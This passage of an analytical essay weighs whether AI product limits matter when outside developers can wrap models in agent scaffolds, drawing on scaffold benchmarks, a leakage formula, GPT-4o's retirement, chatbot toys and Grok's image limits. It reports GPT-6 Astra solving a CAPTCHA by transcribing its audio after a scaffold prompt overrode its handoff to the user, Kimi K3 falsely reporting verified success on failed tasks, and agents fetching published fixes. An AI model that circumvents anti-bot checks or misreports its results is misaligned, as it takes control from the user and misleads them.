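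Model strength explains some of the disagreement. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools helped models with a weak command of the shell, while models that knew the shell well solved more tasks at lower cost with bash alone. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on tasks that included preparing business reports and collecting documents. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Stronger models' scores generally varied less between scaffolds.

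A bare loop also fails when the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two settings of one scaffold. The model fully solved 72 of 169 tasks with the better setting and 43 with the other. With a much larger window, the two settings performed about equally on the same benchmark. Current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, so an outside developer will usually meet this problem only on very long tasks or with a small local model.

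A strong model can do badly in a particular scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in *Finding the Right Fit*. GPT-6 Astra solved 38 of them in PI, a lean scaffold with four tools, and 35 in Codex. Claude Opus 5 solved only 19 in PI, compared with 31 in Claude Code and 36 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Li and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold once, so the smaller gaps may be chance, but the gap between 19 and 36 is probably too large to be chance.

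Records of individual runs show that a small oversight can ruin a loop. PI sets no time limit on shell commands, so if a command hangs, the model receives no output and cannot try anything else. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended this way. GPT-6 Astra reduced the risk by setting its own limit on more than half of its commands. In one task, the model Kimi K3 left an image editor waiting for input both in PI and in the scaffold openJiuwen. PI waited until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model then identified the problem and finished the task.

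Liu and Han traced a similar failure in OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. Many of its failed runs ended when a long reply hit the maximum length. Claude Code asked the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode didn't. Adding Claude Code's request to OpenCode produced no clear improvement, so the missing request may not explain the whole gap.

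Faults like these are easy to fix once a developer finds them, but finding them takes testing. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on coding tasks, includes an extreme example. Liu and Han note that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The work of building an agent therefore includes some days of watching it fail, which the line count leaves out. Developers can avoid much of this work by downloading an open-source scaffold that others have already debugged.

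### Differences in running cost

Two scaffolds can solve the same share of tasks at very different costs. In a 2026 analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases where changing the scaffold cut the cost to about a hundredth without changing accuracy. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so the best change of scaffold cut costs about as much as two years of falling prices.

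The figure of 100 is an extreme, and it depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues measured most scaffolds against one general-purpose program, and many of the alternatives were built for a single benchmark. Some of these specialized scaffolds raised costs, and on one benchmark the same change helped some models and hurt others. An outside developer shouldn't expect a hundredfold saving from good design or a hundredfold penalty for a plain loop.

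*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, or 40 times as many.

Part of that gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a program that resends the conversation at every step. Cached text is also cheaper than new text, so using 40 times the tokens does not necessarily cost 40 times as much.

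Liu and Han priced every token at the model maker's published rates and found smaller gaps. On the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash. One reason is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Sending fewer instructions doesn't guarantee a low bill, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens of the three.

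These differences matter mainly to large operators. Someone who wants an agent to fix ten bugs will hardly notice whether each costs 20 cents or 80. A company that runs a million tasks a month would pay $200,000 at the lower price and $800,000 at the higher, so it has good reason to spend money on its scaffold.

### Training a model inside its maker's scaffold

A model's maker might have an advantage that no outside developer could copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. If the maker runs these attempts inside its own product, the model learns that product's tool names, error messages and other details, such as when it shortens a long conversation. The maker can also adjust the product to suit the model. Outside developers can do the same with their own products, but they can't retrain a model that is available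 only through an API.

Experiments on smaller and open-weight models show that the gains from training depend on the scaffold used in training. *SKT* (2026) trained a model on recordings of successful work in one scaffold and tested it in another. The model improved 50% to 58% as much as it would have with recordings from the test scaffold. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers trained a model on example solutions. It repaired 24.7% of bugs in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the scaffold they had developed alongside it. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

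Training a model in several scaffolds makes it less dependent on any one of them. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained one version of a model in a single scaffold and another version in three, including Codex. In Codex, the first version improved by 4.6 points without having been trained there, and the second improved by 20.3 points. The second version also did better than the first in the scaffold the first was trained in. A provider that sells API access has a commercial reason to train this way, because its customers use many scaffolds.

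It is still conjecture that Anthropic or OpenAI gains much from training a model and scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that joint training could concentrate the industry, since nobody else could match the resulting pair, but they say their data cannot show that Anthropic already benefits. The CORE-Bench team says the jump in Claude Opus 4.5's score might be due to tuning or to unhelpful instructions in the team's own scaffold.

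Later comparisons suggest that any such edge is small or irregular. On Liu and Han's larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 2 points more in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 0.4 to 3.9 points). In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3, consistently did better in Claude Code than in Codex, although neither model comes from Anthropic.

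A better scaffold from the model's maker would hold outside developers back and make a cautious product's limits matter only if the company kept its best agent scaffold to itself. Claude Code and Codex are agents, and outside developers can use them.

### What coding benchmarks leave out

Bug repair is an unusually convenient job for an agent. Everything it needs is in one folder, it can undo any mistake, and a set of tests shows whether it has succeeded. The benchmarks also cut the agent off from the internet, partly to stop cheating. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, uses freshly written tasks, but Epoch AI notes that its agents also work in sealed containers without internet access, and that every current entry on its leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent.

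An agent that books flights has to work on websites whose owners may not want it there. It needs an account with the airline, a way to log in when the site sends a code to the customer's phone, and permission to charge a card. Li and colleagues' study includes a small example in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a message to continue the original task. After the second such message, the model installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle and completed the job.

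The episode supports the wrapper argument in one respect, because a stock sentence in the scaffold was enough to override the model's tendency to hand control back to a person. But it was rare. openJiuwen sent its message in 9 of the model's 120 tasks, and this was the only one where the model succeeded after failing in both other scaffolds.

Scores drop when the work looks more like ordinary office or personal business. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests everyday digital tasks on live services, and the leading configurations of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed about 49% of them. In Harness-Bench, about half of all attempts earned at least 80% of the marks, but only a quarter met every requirement. In one case, an agent collecting documents overlooked a valid declaration that had already been sent, recorded it as missing and issued an unnecessary reminder, and it did not notice the mistake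 when it later checked its own files.

Without a ready-made test, the developer also has to find out whether the agent has finished the task. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. A failed bug repair wastes a dollar or two, and the developer can throw it away. But if an agent that books travel buys a $274 ticket from the wrong airport and reports success, it has spent the customer's money, and someone has to cover the loss.

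How much this matters depends on whom the agent is for. A programmer who builds one for personal use is already logged in, pays with their own card and can put up with an occasional mistake, so the job takes little more work than writing the loop. A developer who sells the same agent to strangers must protect their passwords and card details, keep up with changes to each airline's website, settle who pays for a wrong booking and answer complaints. None of the benchmarks measures that work, and a better model removes only some of it. But the extra work limits how many firms sell agents more than it limits how many people could use one.

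## How much restricted use moves elsewhere

Building an outside agent is easy for some kinds of work, but that doesn't show how many people switch to one after a product blocks their request. The claim that product limits constrain nothing depends on that number.

Let leakage, *L*, be the agent use that reappears elsewhere divided by the agent use that the limit blocks. In the earlier travel example, the assistant declined 1,000 bookings a day and 100 of them went ahead through other agents, so *L* was 0.1. To get from there to an effect on the whole market takes two more quantities: *s*, the product's share of all agent use, and *c*, the part of the product's agent use that the limit blocks. The share of all agent use that the limit removes is

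*s* × *c* × (1 − *L*)

Suppose a product accounts for 40% of agent use and its maker blocks half of that. If 30% of the blocked use moves elsewhere (*L* = 0.3), the limit removes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%, of all agent use. The strong form of the wrapper argument is that all of it moves (*L* = 1), in which case the limit removes nothing. A defender of the argument could claim slightly less, since with *L* at 0.9 the same limit removes only 2% of agent use. These figures, like the others used to explain the formula, are illustrative.

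*L* can also exceed 1. A traveller who subscribes to another company's agent to book one flight may let it handle hotels and email too, in which case the limit has increased agent use. *L* also depends on when it is measured, because a person who gives up in the first week may hear about a rival agent six months later. Counting everyone who joins a rival after the limit overstates leakage, since some of them would have joined anyway.

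### Weighting by harm

Counting users gives a careless traveller the same weight as a professional fraudster. Suppose that 1% of a product's blocked users cause half the harm and that all of them move elsewhere, while only 10% of the other users do. Leakage is then about 11% of users (1% plus a tenth of 99%) but 55% of harm (50% plus a tenth of the other 50%). With *s* and *c* as before, and assuming that the product's share of harm matches its share of use, the limit cuts agent use by 18% but harm by only 9%.

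The gap between 11% and 55% comes entirely from the assumption that the most harmful users are the most likely to move. That assumption fits fraud better than accidents.

A limit can also increase total harm if use moves to a more harmful product. Let *k* be the harm per use in the new product divided by the harm per use in the old one, and let *L* now stand for leakage weighted by harm. The share of all harm removed becomes *s* × *c* × (1 − *kL*), which is negative when *kL* is greater than 1. At 55% leakage, the limit increases total harm once the new product is more than about 1.8 times as harmful per use as the old one. The table gives the change for a few illustrative values, again with *s* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.5.

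| Leakage by harm | New product half as harmful | Equally harmful | Twice as harmful | Four times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% removed | 18% removed | 16% removed | 12% removed |
| 30% | 17% removed | 14% removed | 8% removed | 4% added |
| 55% | 14.5% removed | 9% removed | 2% added | 24% added |
| 100% | 10% removed | nothing | 20% added | 60% added |

The bottom row shows that a limit can do some good even if every user leaves, provided they go somewhere safer. The company that sets the limit has little control over where users go, but it can probably guess. A strict limit is fairly safe if the obvious alternative is a rival with an approval step before payment, and riskier if it is an open-weight model with its refusals trained away.

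### Carbon leakage and crime displacement

The idea comes mainly from climate economics. When one country restricts carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that don't, and economists call the result carbon leakage. They usually measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, the same ratio as *L*. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 25 studies that estimated it with economic models. The average estimate was 14% for policies with no charge on imports.

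Measurements of actual trade can show much higher leakage. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%. Their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall, which implies leakage of about 100%. But China joined the World Trade Organization in the same period, so it is hard to be sure how much of the shift Kyoto caused.

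Some carbon leakage happens without any factory moving. If one group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Something similar could happen with AI while computing power is scarce. A company that blocks long unattended tasks in its own app frees capacity, which it may then sell to API customers who run agents. Agent use would then increase elsewhere even if none of the app's users switched to another product.

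Criminologists study the same problem under the name displacement. A burglar who finds new locks on one street may try the next street, or may come back at another hour with better tools. Like the burglar who comes back, a user who meets a cap on long tasks in an AI product can stay with that product and split the job into short ones.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target (negative leakage). Where there was enough data to compare the two, less crime usually moved nearby than was prevented. However, evaluators mostly look close to the project, so they could miss a burglar who moves to another city.

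These two literatures probably describe different kinds of AI user. A steelmaker competes on cost and sells the same product wherever it operates, so it always has a reason to move. Much theft depends on an easy opportunity, and some of it doesn't happen when that opportunity is gone. A firm that processes thousands of bookings is more like the steelmaker than the opportunistic thief, while the reverse is true of a traveller who would have let an assistant book one flight. Leakage should therefore be higher among businesses than among casual users.

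### GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT

Several times, AI companies have limited a product while leaving people another way to use the model. The best-documented cases involve conversations and images rather than agents, but the question of where people go after a limit is the same.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. The day after the launch, Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the model was still available through the API. He thought there might be a "small but determined rush" of users to outside chat services.

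The longer test began in 2026. On 29 January, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but make no change to the API for the time being. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

The 0.1% figure is the closest thing to a measurement of the blocked use, and it equals about 100,000 people for every 100 million users. It came after GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for six months, so most people had already switched to newer models within ChatGPT. Those who remained had made an effort to keep the old model, and might be expected to make a greater effort to find it again.

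PC Gamer (2026) reported that people who considered themselves to be in relationships with the older models were advising one another on how to move, most often to Anthropic's Claude. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the limit's purpose. A person who moves to Claude has stopped using GPT-4o, but if the aim was to reduce emotional dependence on chatbots, the dependence may have moved with them. The wrapper argument considers only access to the same model through its API, but people can also get around a limit by switching to a rival's product.

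API access was also more limited than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Developers could use the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. But according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models, the company told developers in November 2025 that it would shut this version down on 17 February 2026, four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu adds that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of it. The newest version left in the API dated from November 2024, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reported that fans considered it a poor substitute.

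So OpenAI itself closed most of the gap, apparently as routine maintenance. Its list named gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement, and OpenAI shut that model down in July too. Anyone who rebuilds a product's old behaviour on a company's API can keep it only while the company still serves the model.

People who reached GPT-4o through an outside app may have faced more harm per use. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less prone than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. An outside app would have lacked this switching unless its developer had built something similar, so the most attached users could have had less protection than before.

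The number of people who took this route is unknown. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them by theme, stated reasons and demands. In many posts, users described a way of working or talking that had built up over months, and doubted that the replacement was adequate. The posts are good evidence that users did not regard another model as equivalent, but they don't show where the users went, and they come only from people who cared enough to post. OpenAI could make a rough estimate by checking whether API calls to the old versions rose after 13 February, but it does not appear to have published one.

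### Chatbots in children's toys

Toys fit the wrapper argument more closely, because outside developers used the API to build something the models' makers would not offer themselves. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, told researchers how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes at length. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

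PIRG then tested how hard it was for a would-be toymaker to get access to AI models. Landymore describes the resulting March 2026 report in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The researchers signed up as developers with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, while Anthropic also asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. On three of the platforms, the researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes each time.

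This strongly supports the premise that building on a model is cheap, at least for a chatbot. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG also found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. A rule in the API terms achieves little if the provider doesn't check who signs up.

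Even so, few of these toys are evidence of leakage, which counts only use that the limit pushed elsewhere. Hardly any three-year-olds would otherwise have used ChatGPT, so most conversations with these toys are probably new use that would exist even if ChatGPT admitted children of every age. Suppose 1,000 children talk to a chatbot toy and 20 of them would otherwise have used ChatGPT. Only those 20 belong in *L*, and the age limit may still be keeping many older children off ChatGPT. The other 980 matter a great deal for child safety, but ChatGPT's age limit didn't cause their use and couldn't have prevented it.

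The size of the market is uncertain too. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in March, two US senators reported more than 2,000 results for "AI toys" on Amazon. In November, a coalition of child safety groups found just over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. The larger number probably includes duplicates and unrelated products. Both numbers count listings rather than children who use the toys.

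How well the toys protect children varies by manufacturer. PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, summarised in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find knives, and their filters weakened as conversations went on. Alilo's bunny had also given explicit answers the year before. Kumma, the bear that had started the scandal, now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. In the formula, *k* fell sharply for Kumma within a year because its maker had a reason to fix it, and stayed high for Alilo's bunny.

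The effects of OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy are less certain. By March 2026 FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that the ban was still in force. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have lied, opened a new account under another name, or switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. It told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers on API use to protect minors. It had earlier held toymakers responsible for children's safety.

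A retailer and two states did more to close the gap than the model providers. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay to ask them to stop selling AI toys. By 3 December, Amazon had removed products from eight brands, including Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, according to a list from the advocacy group Fairplay reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon said that sellers of AI toys now needed its approval in advance. Fairplay noted that a few toys were still on sale there and that eBay had not taken similar action.

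California has passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year moratorium starts in February and covers toys for children 12 and under. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon has said it will stop selling the toys in California once the law takes effect.

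Sellers can evade these measures too. Many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an official age range of 16 to 18, and a seller could use the same trick to avoid a law about toys for younger children. But a stuffed animal has to pass through a shop or a warehouse, where somebody can stop it, while an agent can run entirely on a developer's own computer. The toy case therefore probably overstates how well outsiders could close a gap in software.

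### Grok's image limits on X

Of the three cases, Grok's users could move most easily. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was available inside the social network X and in a separate app and website, all under the same ownership. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that a researcher, Genevieve Oh, examined what the Grok account posted over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or about 160,000 a day.

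By 9 January, Grok was telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still did both for free. Even within X, TechSpot found that the limit stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in its mobile app. In the formula, *c* was well below 1, and the nearest alternative was within the same product.

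About a week later X went further, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people in this way, and that X would block all users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where that is illegal, including the United Kingdom. Matthews (2026) reported on 15 January that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok site. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, could still upload a photograph there and have the site edit the person into a bikini. He said the site could produce nudity in ways that Grok on X no longer could. Journalists at The Verge also found that some editing still worked that day.

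xAI could have closed this gap whenever it liked, since it ran both products. The wrapper argument usually pictures an independent developer who defeats a company's limit, but here the company left its own second door open. Complaints about a limit of this kind should go to the company, and they say nothing about whether limits in general can work.

Leakage should have been high, because the separate site was free and needed no programming. It may still have fallen short of 100%, because using the site took more work. On X, a person could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok post the altered version underneath, where her followers would see it. On the separate site, the same person had to save the photograph, upload it, download the result and post it. The extra steps might deter someone acting on impulse, but they wouldn't stop someone set on harassing a particular woman.

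Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved to the separate site. Oh could measure the problem on X because the Grok account posted its images in public. Images made on the separate site stayed private unless somebody shared them, so the same method could not detect them. A fall in the count on X would therefore look like success even if people had only moved.

Estimating leakage would require xAI's records for both products, before and after each change. If, for example, the count on X had dropped by 6,000 an hour and the separate site's had risen by 1,500, leakage would be 25%, or less if the site would have grown anyway. That figure would leave out people who went to other companies' undressing apps. It would also count every image equally, although an image that a harasser posts under a woman's photograph does more damage than one that never leaves his computer.

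## Defaults and what people do with the same model

Leakage measures how many people run into a limit and go elsewhere. Many users never do this, because they leave a product's settings as they are. A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. Users can still choose the alternative, which is in the same product and often a click or two away. If people's use of a model depended only on what they could get from it, defaults would make almost no difference.

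Suppose the maker of the travel assistant adds unattended booking as an option that is off by default. A traveller who wants it has to make the effort to find the right menu and read what the option does. Some travellers will reasonably treat "off" as advice, since the maker presumably knows how often such bookings go wrong. Others will never open the settings and won't know they have a choice. People also tend to treat what they already have as the standard and judge a change by what they might lose.

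*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, pre-selecting an option raised its take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

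The spread around that average is wide. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two went in the opposite direction. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and apparently worse in environmental ones. They also worked better when people could read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Governments sometimes do vary it much. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

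Jachimowicz and colleagues finished collecting studies in 2017, well before anyone could buy an AI agent, so their average is only a rough guide here. If it did apply, and 600 of 1,000 travellers would leave unattended booking on if it were on by default, about 330 would turn it on themselves if it were off by default. Having it off by default would then prevent about 270 unattended bookings a day without refusing anyone.

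### Automatic model choice in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT selects a model by default for hundreds of millions of people. Until then, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, generally had to select it. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, software that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

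The launch also brought new models and new usage limits, so the router may not be the only cause of the change. The figures reflect automatic routing as much as users' own choices. Someone who asked a hard question got a reasoning model without choosing one, and perhaps without having heard of one. A product could route people's tasks to an agent in the same way.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan. They would get the fast model unless they picked a reasoning model themselves. Their use of reasoning models after the change would be more informative, because it would show whether people who had grown used to the slower answers chose those models on their own.

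### The same models in chat and in Claude Code

Anthropic offers its models in a chat app, in Claude Code, and in Cowork, its agent for general office work. The June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares how much users leave to the model in each product. Anthropic used an automated classifier to rate Claude's freedom to make decisions in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

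Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. The difference was modest, about a tenth of the scale's range, but consistent. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The remaining third came from differences in what people made, since an app or a website leaves more choices open than a translation does in any product. The contrast is sharpest for blog posts and articles. People made similar requests in chat or Cowork and in Claude Code, but the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

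Anthropic concludes that the product is likely to matter more than the model in explaining this difference. Opus, a more capable class of model than Anthropic's Sonnet or Haiku, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Yet among sessions that used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

The 0.26 figure holds the model constant but not the kind of work. If a third of it also came from the mix of outputs, the difference for the same work on the same model would be about 0.17 points. But the comparison group includes Cowork, which is also an agent, so chat alone would probably differ more from Claude Code.

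None of this shows that moving a person from the chat app to Claude Code would make them delegate more, because people choose a product to suit the job. A marketing manager who is still working out the argument of a blog post may open the chat app and go back and forth for an hour. The next day, with the outline of another post settled, the same manager may give Claude Code one long prompt and go to lunch. In the data, the second post involves much more delegation than the first, but the manager chose each product to fit an existing plan.

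Different people also prefer different products. Anthropic linked usage data to a survey and found that, after accounting for occupation, the share of women's sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than the share of men's. The share that were automated was 7.3 points lower. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, so the exact figures may not hold more widely, but comparing two products also means comparing two groups of users.

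Anthropic could get closer to an answer with data it already has. The survey links about 9,700 people to up to 20 of their own sessions each from the chat app, Cowork and Claude Code. Comparing each person's chats with their Claude Code sessions would control for any lasting differences between people. Solving the problem of the marketing manager would still require random assignment.

### Automation on Claude.ai and through the API

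Earlier Economic Index reports sorted conversations into automated and augmented use. They counted a conversation as automated even if the person kept sending feedback, as long as Claude did the work. Augmented use included learning about a subject and asking for comments on one's own work.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that by August 2025 automated use had overtaken augmented use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Among customers who called the model through the API, 77% of use was automated. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), published the following January, reported that augmented use again exceeded automated use on Claude.ai, while about three quarters of API use was still automated. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, reported that augmentation had risen slightly further on Claude.ai and that automation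 had fallen sharply on the API. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026), a summary of the March report, gives the exact shares for Claude.ai in February.

| Month of the sample | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
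| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | sharply lower |

Small changes in this table mean little. When Appel and colleagues repeated the August classification with an older Claude model as the judge, the automated share on Claude.ai was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the whole fall between August and November, and Anthropic also changed the judge between those reports. Anthropic suggested that new product features, such as file creation and memory, might have encouraged more collaborative use, but the change of judge might also explain the fall.

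The gap between Claude.ai and the API in 2025 is much too large for that explanation. Developers who get the bare model mostly use it to hand over whole tasks, which at first seems to favour the wrapper argument. But part of the gap comes from how Anthropic collects the records. It sees whole conversations on Claude.ai, while each API record is a single request and reply. If a customer exchanges ten messages with another company's chat app built on Claude, the sample may contain only one request and its reply, which looks like a task with no back-and-forth.

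Automated use also differs from agent use. "Translate this paragraph into French" is highly automated but leaves the model almost nothing to decide. A program that sends Claude thousands of emails to sort under fixed labels is automated in the same sense. Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai gave the model more autonomy on average than API customers did, although their use was less automated. A high automated share on the API therefore shows that developers build unattended processes, many of which are far from being agents that plan and act for themselves.

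The fall in February 2026 probably reflects the sample more than developers' habits. Anthropic notes that the data include Claude Code, which had become a large part of API traffic. Claude Code splits one coding job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* likewise attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

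The March report also says that augmentation on the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply at the same time, many records must have fitted neither group, as one might expect of fragments from a longer job. Coding work was moving from back-and-forth on Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API, largely through Anthropic's own agent, so the fall doesn't show that developers had given up on automation.

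### Two tutors on GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a school experiment with random assignment, which the Claude data lack. The researchers built two mathematics tutors on GPT-4, with the same chat window, and tested them at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. GPT Base had a short instruction to act as a tutor and help with the current problem. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, along with the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them.

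Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then practised on their own. Depending on their class, they had GPT Base, GPT Tutor, or only their notes and textbook. Afterwards they sat an exam on very similar problems without any of these aids. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades.

The table gives scores from 0 to 1. The figure for each tutor is the textbook group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect.

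| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no clear difference) |

The students misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

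GPT Tutor had both a rule about hints and the solutions in its instructions, so its better results can't all be credited to the rule. GPT-4 was bad at these problems, and GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for it. But wrong answers don't seem to explain most of the harm to GPT Base's students. If they did, the harm should have been greatest on exam problems whose practice versions the model usually got wrong, and the data show at most a weak pattern of that kind. Bastani and colleagues think the students used GPT Base as a crutch, asking for solutions instead of working them out.

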